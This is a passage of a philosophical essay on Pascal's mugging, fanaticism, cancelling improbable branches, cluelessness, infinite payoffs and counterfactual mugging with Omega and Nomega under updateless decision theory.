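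If Pascal applied the same method to his own prospects, he would keep his wallet, since the median result of paying is the loss of a day. But the homeowner in the first section would never buy insurance if she used this method. Her house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down, so the median cost of going uninsured is zero. A rule that lets Pascal ignore the Mugger because his promise is improbable can easily lead the homeowner to ignore the risk of fire. Proposals to treat small enough probabilities as zero have the same problem.

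### Accepting the gamble

*Fanaticism* is the view that, for any modest certain gain and any probability above zero, some gain is so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the certain gain. Maximising expected value with unbounded utility implies this view. Wilkinson (2020, *In Defense of Fanaticism*) argues that we should accept it because every way of avoiding it is worse. He asks readers to imagine choosing between giving $2,000 to do a modest amount of good for certain and giving it for a tiny chance of doing vastly more.

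A series of trades shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose a woman is certain to receive one happy day. Someone offers to multiply the reward by ten if she lets them reduce her chance of getting it to 99.9 per cent of its current level. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does each further trade on the same terms. After about 36,800 trades, she has roughly one chance in 10 quadrillion of receiving 10^36,800 happy days and will otherwise get nothing, and she is a fanatic if she is happy with this gamble.

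If she isn't, she has to refuse one of the trades or say that each made her better off while all of them together made her worse off. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that every theory must be reckless, like the fanatic's, or so timid that it sometimes requires turning down an arbitrarily large improvement to avoid a tiny extra risk, or else allow circular preferences. Bounded utility makes her timid, because once the reward's utility is near the ceiling, even multiplying the reward by ten adds too little utility to justify losing a thousandth of her chance.

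Wilkinson lists four problems with rejecting fanaticism. First, a non-fanatic must decline attractive trades like these. Second, she must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability change her mind. Third, her choices may have to depend on remote events that she can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Bounded utility can have this effect if it applies to the total value in the world's history: the more happy lives there were then, the closer the world is to the upper bound and the less it matters whether she helps anyone now. Fourth, she will often not rank two gambles the way she already knows she would if she learned more. Tarsney's rule has this problem when the background total determines what she must accept.

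These problems are serious, but most of them appear only in long series of trades or in comparisons that nobody has to make. The problem with fanaticism is easier to notice. A fanatic should give her wallet to a stranger who offers no evidence, if his promise is large enough, and should neglect any public health programme for a 10^-30 chance of a sufficiently good future. The usual defence of maximising expected value is that it does best over many choices, but she would have to meet about 10 quadrillion muggers like Bostrom's before she could expect one to keep his promise.

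Accepting fanaticism also leaves de Blanc's problem unsolved. A fanatic can rank a long shot above a certain gain if she considers only those possibilities. But if she includes every computable hypothesis and has unbounded utility, neither paying nor refusing has an expected value, so she can't use expected value to decide whether to hand over her wallet.

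## Many gods and many muggers: improbable branches that cancel

Pascal can also keep his wallet without changing his beliefs, values or decision rule, by checking whether he added up all the branches. His sum included a branch in which paying brings an enormous reward, but none in which refusing does. Critics have made a similar objection to the real Blaise Pascal's wager since the eighteenth century.

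Pascal's wager is the argument that people should try to believe in God even if they think God probably doesn't exist. According to the argument, believers gain infinite happiness if God exists, and everything else at stake is finite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so believing has the higher expected value.

The *many-gods objection* is that Pascal considered only one god. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, trace it to Denis Diderot in 1746. A jealous god might damn anyone who worships a rival, and a rationalist god might punish people who believe out of self-interest. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, also mentions a forgiving god who would give infinite happiness to both believers and unbelievers. Once the calculation includes these gods, believing in Pascal's God no longer obviously has the higher expected value.

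The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that rival gods create a problem for the wager only if they too award infinite utility. A god who gave atheists a thousand happy years would not change the result of Pascal's calculation.

One might also object that critics invent some of these gods only to cancel out the others. Chen and Rubio include a god who rewards atheists and damns everyone else, and they propose "Silly Theism" as the technical name for such religions, which nobody believes in. If a god with millions of worshippers is more probable than one invented for a philosophical argument, the two don't cancel.

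Pascal's wager can work with a finite reward. Hájek observes that there will presumably only ever be finitely many people, so among the positive (and not infinitely small) probabilities they give God, one is the smallest. A large enough finite reward would make believing the better bet even at that probability. The wager is then Pascal's mugging with God in place of the Mugger, and the many-gods objection should apply to both.

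### A stranger in the alley

Hiller and Hasan use the objection to rescue Bostrom's Pascal. In their dialogue, he has run out of answers to the Mugger and the Boss and is reaching for his wallet when a Mysterious Stranger asks what would happen if he turned down the offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. One of the Mugger's companions might give him just as many precisely because he refused. The Mugger calls this outlandish, but his own case depends on giving every possible event a probability above zero, so he has to give this one a probability above zero too.

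Pascal first suggests that all scenarios that break the laws of nature are equally unlikely. The Mugger replies that some of them are combinations of others and should therefore be less likely. The Stranger claims, more carefully, that for each remote outcome of paying, there is a remote outcome of refusing with the same probability and reward.

For example, Pascal's wallet might grow wings and fly into a sink. It is more likely to land in the Mugger's sink if the Mugger has taken it home, so this outcome depends on what Pascal does. But as far as Pascal can tell, it is just as likely to land in his own sink if he keeps it. If all the remote outcomes pair off in this way, they add the same amount to the value of paying and the value of refusing. The only difference left is that Pascal loses his wallet if he pays, so he should keep it.

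According to Hiller and Hasan, the Mugger tricks Pascal by making him notice remote possibilities on only one side of the choice. They call a possibility *decision-theoretically salient* when an agent has included it in her calculation. The Mugger has made one such possibility salient, the reward for paying. Once Pascal notices an equal and opposite possibility that he had overlooked, he can set the reward aside and still maximise expected value.

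Canceling improbable branches against each other is different from treating small probabilities as zero. Pascal agrees that driving his car has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions. It has an even smaller chance of making the world better, so he should count the difference.

The Mugger tries to show that Pascal's method would also make Pascal ignore ordinary dangers. The Mugger might knock him out in ten seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or ten seconds plus two quadrillionths, and so on. Each possibility has a minute probability, and someone who ignored them all would see no reason to step back. But moving away makes each one less likely, and staying put has no offsetting safety benefit. Pascal therefore includes them all in his calculation and quickly steps back.

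The same test gives a sensible answer to a case that Hájek and Jackson credit to Kaczmarek in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives, and she will release it if a man gives her his wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but handing over the wallet seems more reasonable than paying the Mugger. A rule that ignored every probability below some threshold might dismiss both offers. Cancellation treats them differently, because nobody has a comparable reason to think the warlord would release the medicine if the man kept his wallet.

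### How exact the match must be

Suppose that paying costs 5 and that the mugger delivers a benefit V with probability p. In an opposite branch, which has probability q, paying takes V away. The expected value of paying, compared with refusing, is then

(p − q) × V − 5.

The formula is the same if people who refuse get V in the opposite branch, as the Stranger imagines, because paying then means missing out on V.

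Suppose V is 10^20, p is 10^-16 and paying costs 5. An agent who counts p and omits q values paying at 9,995. If she includes the opposite branch and its probability q equals p, paying is worth −5. If q is 1 per cent smaller than p, the difference is 10^-18 and paying is worth 95.

| p − q | Value of paying if V = 10^20 | Value of paying if V = 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-18 | 95 | about a trillion |
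| 10^-25 | just above −5 | 99,995 |
| 0 | −5 | −5 |
| −10^-18 | −105 | about minus a trillion |

Refusing is better only if p − q is less than 5/V. When p is 10^-16 and V is 10^20, q can't be more than one part in 2,000 below p. Raising V to 10^30 shrinks that limit to one part in 20 trillion. If the mugger can promise as much as he likes and p exceeds q by any fixed amount, he can name a V large enough to make paying worthwhile.

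The difference between p and q would therefore have to shrink at least as fast as V grows. Hanson's leverage penalty makes p itself shrink that fast. An exact symmetry would be neater because it would keep the difference at zero for every V and let p be as large as the evidence suggests.

An imbalance in the other direction also has strange results. If q exceeds p by 10^-18 and V is 10^20, paying is worth −105, so an agent should spend up to 105 to stop herself from paying. If V is 10^30, she should spend up to about a trillion. She can walk past the mugger without either paying or spending to prevent it only if p and q are very nearly equal.

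The Stranger accepts this, telling the Mugger that if the two totals differ, "then maybe he should take your offer." The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's demand for an exact match, so the many-muggers argument succeeds only if Pascal has good reason to expect one.

### What the Mugger's words are worth

The most obvious reason to doubt that the branches cancel is that the Mugger has promised to reward Pascal for paying, and nobody has promised to reward him for refusing. If promises predict people's actions even slightly better than chance, the probability that he is rewarded for paying (p) should be larger than the probability that he is rewarded for refusing (q).

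Hiller and Hasan reply that the Mugger's speech is evidence against his story, because an ordinary crook is much more likely to want Pascal's wallet than someone who could hand out quadrillions of happy days. Suppose Pascal starts with a probability of 10^-16 that a stranger has such powers, and thinks someone with them is a thousand times less likely to try to take his wallet than someone without them. By Bayes' theorem, the attempt should lower his probability to about 10^-19.

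This is a good reason to trust the Mugger less than before he spoke. But Pascal needs to compare p with q, and the Mugger's speech may have lowered both. Imagine two kinds of powerful being, one that rewards people who pay muggers and one that rewards people who refuse, and suppose that Pascal initially finds them equally likely. If the first kind is r times as likely as the second to be behind an offer like this, then after hearing it he should think that p is r times q. With q at 10^-16 and V at 10^20, paying is worth

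10,000 × (r − 1) − 5,

which is positive if r is greater than 1.0005.

It is hard to see how anyone could know that r is below 1.0005. A being that rewards payers has an obvious reason to announce its terms, while one that rewards refusers might send a false mugger as a test of character or might say nothing. If r were only one half, Pascal should give up about 5,000 to avoid paying. Hiller and Hasan's Stranger says that the Mugger's story is no more likely than the prospect of bliss for keeping the wallet, but he offers no way to measure either probability that precisely.

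Their answer is more convincing when nobody has made an offer. Hájek and Jackson ask why Pascal should wait for a mugger, since any random person in a stadium might secretly have the same powers and reward him for handing over his wallet. That person might equally give him many days of misery for it. They find it hard to see how the sum would turn out with all such scenarios included, and say it may be tempting to round the small probabilities down to zero. But if the stranger has given no sign of what she would reward, Pascal has no apparent reason to favour one scenario over the other, and he can let them cancel without rounding anything.

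The Stranger's claim is weakest in the case it was meant to address, because the Mugger, by speaking, gives Pascal information about one possibility and none about its opposite.

### Equal ignorance

Pascal might say that he has no more reason to expect a reward for paying than for refusing, so he should give them equal probability. This argument applies the *principle of indifference*. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, states the principle in terms of *evidential symmetry*, which holds between possibilities when a person's evidence favours none of them over the others. The principle requires a person to consider mutually exclusive possibilities equally likely if they are evidentially symmetric for her. For example, if she knows only that a coin has two sides and that somebody is about to toss it, she should give heads a probability of one half.

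The principle of indifference can contradict itself. Suppose a woman knows only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and that each book has a cover of a single colour. If she divides the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a probability of one half. If she divides them into ten colours, including red, it gives red one tenth, even though her evidence is the same.

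Pascal's muggers raise the same problem. If Pascal divides powerful beings into those who reward payers and those who reward refusers, and gives each kind equal probability, p equals q. But he could instead divide them into those who reward payers to keep a promise, those who reward payers because they admire generosity, and those who reward refusers because they admire thrift. Giving these three kinds equal probability would make p twice q, and paying would look like an excellent bet.

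Many philosophers have abandoned the principle of indifference because of such cases, but Greaves thinks this goes too far. Doctors interpret medical trials by starting from a "flat" prior, which is a form of indifference, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop. She argues that some restricted version of the principle must be true, though nobody has yet worked out exactly what the restriction is.

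Greaves gives the example of a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the road. Stopping to help would delay other people by a few seconds, which could change which children they conceive, and one of those children might be the ancestor of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But for every story in which helping leads to the dictator, there is an exact counterpart in which not helping does. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*. The person has no idea what the distant effects will be, but because the stories match, she should give each one the same probability as its counterpart. The stories then cancel out when she compares the expected values of helping and not helping, so she can decide by the effects she can foresee.

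The actual effects almost certainly won't cancel. Suppose an act has a million independent effects, each equally likely to make the world better or worse by 1 unit. The expected total is zero, but the actual total will typically be about 800 units from zero, which could easily exceed the benefit of helping an old lady across a road. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that any given act will turn out better than an alternative. Cancellation in expectation is therefore a reason to ignore these effects in ex ante or interim evaluation, but not in ex post evaluation, where helping the old lady may turn out to have been a disaster.

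### Conflicting reasons

Greaves contrasts these cases with *complex cluelessness*, in which a person has some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. She gives the example of donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators estimate how many young children the nets will save. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and the consequences could be larger than the direct benefit.

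Some people argue that the world has too many people, and others that it has too few. Unlike the mirror-image stories about the dictator, these arguments rest on different facts and may differ in strength, so the principle of indifference gives the donor no reason to treat them as equally good. Greaves also mentions a worry that foreign charities make governments less likely to provide good healthcare. That worry has no exact counterpart either.

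The Mugger's offer seems closer to the bednets than to the old lady. His promise is some reason to expect a reward for paying. But a powerful being wouldn't need a wallet, which is a reason to distrust the promise, and such a being might be testing Pascal's judgement, which is a reason to refuse. These reasons differ in kind, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they balanced to within one part in 2,000.

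One response to complex cluelessness, which Greaves explores, is to represent the agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, all of which her evidence allows, rather than by a single one. If p − q ranges from −10^-18 to 10^-18 across these functions, and V is 10^20, the expected value of paying ranges from −105 to 95.

Whether she may refuse then depends on a further rule. A liberal rule forbids an act only if some alternative is better according to every function in the set, so she may either pay or refuse. A restrictive rule forbids an act if an alternative is better according to even one function, so she may do neither. On a third view, it is indeterminate whether paying is permissible and whether refusing is. Greaves finds this view the most promising way to explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable. The many-muggers argument was meant to show that Pascal has a clear reason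 to keep his wallet, but he has none under any of these rules.

Greaves is unsure how important complex cluelessness is. Choosing a degree course or giving up caffeine can also involve conflicting reasons, and most people decide without much distress. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Perfectly matched alternatives are hard to find. Someone choosing between two chairs may notice that one is slightly nearer or slightly older, and either difference could have distant effects. In ordinary life such differences are too small to matter, but a large enough V magnifies them.

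Hiller and Hasan say their argument works against the mugger who wants a pint only to the extent that the distant effects of everyday acts are symmetrical, and they think at least some are. A project designed to prevent human extinction is harder to dismiss this way, even if its chance of success is tiny, because its designers can presumably give reasons to expect it to help that are not equally reasons to expect harm.

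### When the payoffs are infinite

Infinite payoffs of opposite sign usually do not cancel, and they leave the agent with no answer. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) describes the standard way of extending the ordinary numbers to include infinity. Infinity times any positive number is infinity, infinity plus any finite number is infinity, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. If paying brings infinite happiness with probability p and infinite misery with probability q, its expected value is therefore undefined, even if p and q are equal.

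The expected value is also undefined when the two probabilities are far apart. Chen and Rubio compare a coin that gives a nine-in-ten chance of infinite happiness and a one-in-ten chance of infinite misery with a coin that reverses these odds. Anyone should prefer the first coin, but the standard arithmetic doesn't define an expected value for either.

An infinite reward creates a problem for Pascal's wager even without a rival god. Hájek imagines someone who tosses a coin and tries to believe in God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this policy has the same expected value as trying to believe outright. Going for a beer also has the same expected value, since the drinker might end up believing anyway. Pascal relied on infinity to make the probability of God's existence irrelevant, but the probability of coming to believe then becomes irrelevant too.

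Chen and Rubio avoid these results by using *surreal numbers*, a system invented by the mathematician John Conway that includes infinite numbers and follows the usual rules of arithmetic. If ω is one of these infinite numbers, then half of ω is smaller than ω, ω + 1 is larger, and ω − ω is 0. The expected value of paying becomes

(p − q) × ω − 5.

If p equals q, paying is worth −5, as in the finite case. If p exceeds q by any ordinary positive number, however small, paying has infinite value, and the mugger no longer has to raise his offer.

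The exception is an *infinitesimal* difference, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If p − q is 1/ω, the first term is 1 and paying is worth −4. Hájek notes that infinitesimal probabilities may suit someone who can think of infinitely many gods and has no reason to favour any of them.

Chen and Rubio use surreal numbers to analyze the many-gods objection. In their example, Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else. A life with no god is worth 100.

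| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worship Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, worshipping Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10. If they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, worshipping Zeus is worth 0.1ω + 50 and atheism is worth 0.3ω + 50. Athena adds the same amount to both options, so she doesn't affect which is better. Zeus and Apollo want opposite things, so the better option is the one favoured by whichever of them is more probable.

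The gods cancel only if the evidence for them is equally good. This undermines Pascal's claim that people should believe in God however weak the evidence is, but it doesn't show that they should ignore religion. In Chen and Rubio's example, Theresa gives Odin a probability of 0.6 and Ra 0.4, and each offers his followers an afterlife worth ω. Following Odin is better by 0.2ω, so no amount of money could make following Ra the better choice for her.

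The size of an infinite payoff also matters. In another example, Apollo's reward is infinitely larger than anything Zeus offers, so atheism is the best option even if Zeus is five times as probable as Apollo. Two infinite payoffs of opposite sign cancel only if they are equal in both size and probability, and it is unclear what evidence could show that they are.

Hájek objects that surreal numbers don't fit what Pascal believed. Pascal thought of salvation as the best thing possible, so nothing could improve it, whereas ω + 1 is better than ω. Bartha tries to meet this objection by giving up absolute utilities and comparing differences. The utility of A relative to B, measured from a base outcome Z, is

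(U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z)).

Suppose a mugger might send an agent who pays him to heaven, with probability p, or to hell, with probability q. Otherwise she will have an ordinary life, as she certainly will if she refuses. Let h be the relative utility of an ordinary life, meaning that she would be indifferent between that life and a gamble with probability h of heaven and otherwise hell. Paying is better when p × (1 − h) is greater than q × h. If h is one half, p must be greater than q. But if she dreads hell so much that h is 0.9, p must be more than nine times q, so equal probabilities give her a strong reason to refuse.

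Infinite totals can also arise when every payoff is finite, as with the Boss's endless series of offers, each worth up to a millionth of a day. Hiller and Hasan suggest matching each offer with an equal reward for refusing, so that every pair adds up to zero. However, the total depends on the order of addition. Suppose Pascal first adds the ten million smallest rewards for paying, then alternately subtracts one reward for refusing and adds one for paying. He counts the same rewards, but the total approaches ten days instead of zero, so he should hand over his wallet.

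## The predictor who rewards refusal

Opposite branches can also change the verdict on counterfactual mugging, in which an agent who has lost a coin toss must decide whether to give Omega $100. The ex ante case for paying included only two branches, heads and tails, with Omega in both. But before Omega appeared, the agent had no more reason to expect a predictor who rewards payers than one who rewards refusers. She might just as well have lived in a world with *Nomega*, a predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega after tails and nothing to anyone who would pay. Nomega never asks her for money and bases its decision on its prediction of how she would answer Omega.

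Suppose she initially considers the two predictors equally likely.

| Branch | Probability | Policy of paying Omega | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.5 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

On these figures, a follower of UDT should refuse. People who refuse usually argue that the agent should act on what she now knows, which is that the coin landed tails. The Nomega argument instead accepts ex ante evaluation and claims only that its supporters left out a branch. But Omega is standing in front of her, so she knows that Nomega won't reward her. If she refuses because of this argument, she keeps her $100 for the sake of a reward she will never receive, which is what refusers find strange about paying.

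### How probable Omega has to be

Let w be Omega's share of the total probability she gives to the two predictors. Paying is worth 4,950 × w and refusing is worth 10,000 × (1 − w), so paying is better if

4,950 × w > 10,000 × (1 − w).

This simplifies to 14,950 × w > 10,000, so w must be above about 0.67. She should therefore pay if Omega is more than about 2.02 times as probable as Nomega. Worlds that contain neither predictor add the same amount to both policies, so she can ignore them. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, whether they are near one half or near one in a trillion.

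Omega needs this advantage mainly because it rewards payers only after heads, while Nomega always rewards refusers. If Nomega also tossed a coin and rewarded refusers only after heads, w would need to be only slightly above one half.

The list of predictors is still incomplete. *Yes-mega* is Nomega's opposite, and gives $10,000 to anyone who would pay Omega and nothing to anyone who would refuse. Write o, n and y for the probabilities of Omega, Nomega and Yes-mega. Paying is now better if

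4,950 × o + 10,000 × y > 10,000 × n,

or equivalently if n − y is less than 0.495 × o. When Nomega and Yes-mega are equally probable, the left-hand side of that condition is zero and paying wins again. For example, if Omega has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each, paying is worth $4,975 and refusing is worth $2,500.

Someone could answer with a richer Nomega who gives refusers $1,000,000, and a defender of paying could reply with a Yes-mega who gives payers the same amount. The next table adds these predictors one at a time, each with the same probability, and lists the expected values divided by that probability.

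| Predictors counted | Paying | Refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | 4,950 | 0 | Pay |
| Omega and Nomega | 4,950 | 10,000 | Refuse |
| The same, plus Yes-mega | 14,950 | 10,000 | Pay |
| The same, plus a rich Nomega | 14,950 | 1,010,000 | Refuse |
| The same, plus a rich Yes-mega | 1,014,950 | 1,010,000 | Pay |

The better policy changes with every row, even though Omega stays the same. Someone who stops at the second row makes the same mistake as someone who stops at the first, because each counts an improbable predictor and leaves out its opposite. The argument from Nomega is a good criticism of people who consider only Omega, but it gives no better reason to choose a policy than their argument does.

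The probabilities of Nomega and Yes-mega don't have to match nearly as closely as Pascal needed. Even if Nomega is twice as probable as Yes-mega, paying is still better as long as Nomega is at least slightly less probable than Omega. The margin is large because Omega's prize is as big as Nomega's. If Nomega and Yes-mega each offered $10 billion, n could exceed y by only about one two-millionth of o before refusing became better.

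### Whether Omega has an opposite

If every predictor had an equally probable opposite, Omega would have one too, and the advantage of paying would disappear from the table. A predictor's opposite would treat payers as the original treats refusers, and vice versa. Omega's opposite would therefore give the same speech as Omega but would be lying about its rules, because after heads it would give $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay. The puzzle stipulates that the agent has excellent reason to trust Omega, so she can consider the liar much less probable.

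This definition causes a problem for other pairs, although it seems reasonable. A Nomega might truthfully announce that it rewards people who would refuse Omega. By the same definition, its opposite makes the same announcement but rewards people who would pay, so it is also a liar. If honest predictors are more probable than liars, the two no longer cancel.

One can repair the definition by reversing what the predictor announces as well as what it does. The opposite of an honest Nomega is then an honest Yes-mega. Omega's new opposite truthfully tells the agent that after heads it would have given her $10,000 if she were someone who would refuse *its* request for $100. This predictor doesn't weaken the case for paying Omega, because she can tell the two apart. She can adopt a policy of paying Omega and refusing the other, just as the homeowner could adopt a policy of buying insurance after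 one report and not after another. Only a predictor whose reward depends on how she would answer Omega can make paying Omega a worse policy.

Nomega therefore has an equal opposite, Yes-mega, but Omega has none. The repair doesn't prove that Nomega and Yes-mega are equally probable, however. That claim still depends on the principle of indifference, which led Pascal to conflicting conclusions about his muggers.

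### Leaving Nomega out of the problem

Nesov, who invented counterfactual mugging, replied that the argument from Nomega proves too much, because people could reach any conclusion by adding predictors like this to a problem. They could add one who pays $50,000 to people who would give Omega the $100, one who rewards betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma, or one who rewards cooperation. Nobody could then usefully discuss any of the standard problems using a theory like UDT, so he concluded that it is reasonable to exclude such predictors.

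The argument applies even to the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where someone who always pays finishes $9,900 ahead whichever way the coin lands. If there is also an equally probable Nomega who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse, always paying has an expected value of $4,950 and never paying has one of $5,000. A follower of UDT who considers only these two predictors should therefore turn down a certain $9,900.

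Thought experiments normally exclude irrelevant possibilities. A person analysing Newcomb's problem doesn't consider the chance that a refrigerator will fall from the sky and crush the boxes. But the refrigerator is easier to dismiss than Nomega, because an agent who updates can see that none has fallen, whereas an agent who never updates can't dismiss Nomega by noticing that Omega came instead. A puzzle can fairly exclude Nomega, but that doesn't show that a real agent with a broad prior should pay.

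Nesov also suggested that the exclusion may be unnecessary. If the agent doesn't know anything specific about the other predictors, their possible incentives favor different choices and almost certainly cancel out. If she knew that a Nomega was operating, however, he thought she should refuse. He thought the harder problem was how to keep Omega in the calculation, since to an agent who knows little enough, Omega is just one more improbable predictor with its own peculiar incentive.

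### Whether Nomega is more complicated

A more ambitious reply is that Nomega is less probable than Omega because it takes longer to describe. Nomega bases its reward on how the agent would answer Omega, so a description of Nomega seems to include a description of Omega plus something more. Under Solomonoff's prior, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description, 100 extra bits would make Nomega about 10^30 times less probable than Omega. The agent only needs Omega to be 2.02 times as probable as Nomega, so just over one extra bit would be enough.

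One version of the reply widens the gap further. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe Omega and 1,000 bits to describe a general sort of predictor who rewards people for what they would do in some other world. Specifying that the other world is the one with Omega takes another 1,000 bits. The prior probability is then about 2^-1000 for Omega and about 2^-2000 for a predictor who rewards refusing Omega.

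But it isn't clear that Nomega's description is longer at all. After heads, Omega also has to predict how the agent would respond to a request that it never makes. Both descriptions therefore contain a request, a prediction and a reward, and Omega's also contains a coin toss. Nomega's has to attribute the request to someone else, which may add a few bits. That would be enough to favour paying, but the difference is much less secure than a figure of 100 or 1,000 suggests.

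The reply also fails if Nomega's prize is large enough. With 100 extra bits and no Yes-mega, refusing becomes better once Nomega offers more than about 6 × 10^33 dollars, and a number that large takes very few bits to write down. Solomonoff's prior had the same problem with Pascal's mugging. Complexity may be more useful as an argument for pairing Nomega with Yes-mega, because their descriptions differ only in whether they name payers or refusers. Even then, a one-bit difference would make one twice as probable as the other.

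Some predictors who reward refusal can be described without mentioning Omega or its coin. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an agent whose prior gives her an even chance of living on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake and greatly reward anyone whose policy agrees with an updating decision theory, so a description of them has to include updating. A follower of UDT with this prior will refuse to pay Omega on Earth if the lizards' reward is larger than what she expects to gain from paying, which is $4,950 if she is sure to meet Omega on Earth.

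### A verdict that depends on the prior

Demski uses Lizard World to show what people assume when they say that followers of UDT pay Omega. People imagine a realistic agent who has lived and learned for some time and has strong evidence that she is facing the problem described. They also assume that nothing else in her prior gives her a reason to act differently. Demski finds this assumption implausible for a follower of UDT with a broad prior, because such a prior assigns some probability to very many strange worlds.

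CDT and EDT also depend on a prior, but an agent who follows either theory updates. If she gave Lizard World an even chance at birth, a few years on Earth will have made it irrelevant to her decisions. A follower of UDT still gives Lizard World its original weight whenever a reward there depends on what she does on Earth. If she meets Omega only in a branch with a prior probability of 10^-20, paying adds about 5 × 10^-17 dollars to the ex ante total, and a predictor with a probability of 10^-19 could outweigh that with a reward of $500. The less probable a problem is, the more easily outcomes elsewhere in the prior can determine what UDT recommends in it.

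The man in front of MacAskill's bomb has the same difficulty. A policy of taking the bomb saves him $100 nearly every time, assuming no other predictor rewards people for leaving visible bombs alone. Demski's standard of prior-optimality gives a clear answer here only because the problem specifies a clear prior.

To apply UDT to a problem written in English, one must first translate the description into a prior. Demski notes that this is easy for Newcomb's problem, where one can take the description at face value. In counterfactual mugging, the description says that the coin landed tails, and taking this at face value would give heads a prior probability of zero. People therefore set heads back to one half. The description also says that Omega exists, but they leave that probability at one. Demski thinks this translation is important and deserves study. Stating the prior in the puzzle would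 remove the ambiguity, but it wouldn't explain why that prior should guide the agent.

### Which knowledge to set aside

A natural objection to Nomega is that the agent can see Omega, so she has much better reason to believe in Omega. But she has equally good reason to believe that the coin landed tails, and if she updates on both facts, she has no ex ante reason to pay. If she updates on neither, she has to consider Nomega. She pays without considering Nomega only if she updates on Omega's presence but not on the coin toss.

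| What she sets aside | What she takes as given | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Omega exists and the coin landed tails | Refuse |
| The toss | Omega exists and the coin is fair | Pay |
| The toss and Omega's existence | Various predictors might exist | Pay if n − y is less than 0.495 × o |
| Everything | Only the beliefs she should have without evidence | Depends on her whole prior |

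If she sets everything aside, her policy can still respond to evidence, as in the sandwich case, but she chooses it using the original probabilities of lizards and Nomegas. If her utility is unbounded, de Blanc's theorems suggest that the policies may have no expected values to compare.

Omega can't easily help her by proving that no Nomega exists before asking for $100. In another branch, Nomega could prove that no Omega exists and then reward her if she would have refused to pay. Both proofs can be sound, because each concerns a different branch. A follower of UDT who cares about both branches would need Omega to show that Nomega had been impossible, or much less probable than Omega, from the start. Nesov has reportedly admitted that he doesn't know what he would do if Omega really appeared.

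Nesov takes the standpoint of someone who knows Omega's rules but not how the coin landed. His agent is never in that position, because she learns about the game and the result together. Asked why she should set aside her knowledge of the toss but not of Omega, he concedes that UDT aims to set aside all knowledge, and he defends the narrower choice because it gives her a problem she can solve. That is a sensible reason to study the problem in this form but a weak reason to hand over $100, since she could make the problem even easier by setting nothing aside.

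She could instead set aside only what she has learned about matters still unsettled when Omega fixed its rules. Omega already existed and the coin hadn't landed, so she should pay. This principle is simple, and it explains why the toss seems different from Omega's existence. But which branches count then depends on Omega's place in the story. In Nomega's branch, an agent who follows this principle receives nothing because of what she would have done for a predictor who isn't there. She could avoid that loss by taking a wider standpoint, just as the ordinary refuser could avoid missing Omega's reward.

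Another approach is to set aside a fact while it is recent but eventually accept it. Demski motivates this with an Omega who tosses the coin once and comes back every week. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100 every week forever. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 for every week in which she would have paid after tails. If one payment is a good deal ex ante, so are a hundred, and an agent who follows UDT never stops paying. By the hundredth week she has paid $10,000 for the benefit of a version of herself who never existed, and many people who would pay once may begin to feel foolish.

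Demski's condition of *Eventual Learning* would let her stop. At each moment she applies UDT with probabilities updated on everything she had learned by some earlier time, which keeps moving forward. With a delay of one year, she pays Omega for about 52 weeks and then accepts that the coin landed tails. She also eventually stops caring about the lizards. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, she can still pay each time, because she has not yet updated on the latest toss.

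This would also explain why people are more willing to pay when Omega is a regular part of life, as LessWrong reports Yudkowsky has argued. If Omegas have been visiting people for centuries, the agent knew about them long before she learned of the toss, so she can set aside the toss without having to consider Nomega again. But Nesov's agent learns about Omega and the toss at the same time, so any rule based on delay treats them alike. She must either set both aside and consider Nomega, or set neither aside and refuse.

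Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. An agent who updates, even slowly, may want to commit to not updating, and a critic could say that by updating she ignores a good reason to keep paying. Demski answers that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good. He imagines people who are building an AI system that follows UDT but don't know which of two priors better represents human beliefs. They would want the system to find out, instead of permanently treating each as half right. A person who isn't sure which prior she endorses is in a similar position, so she may have reason to update on some matters and not on others.

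This suggests a principle based on how far she trusts her probabilities. She has excellent reason to give a fair coin even odds, but hardly any to assume a particular ratio of Omegas to Nomegas. She might therefore evaluate policies from before the toss, but not from before she learned that Omega exists. This seems the most promising way to justify paying Nesov's Omega. It still needs an argument for ignoring poor estimates, because being unable to estimate the probability of Nomega doesn't make Nomega improbable.

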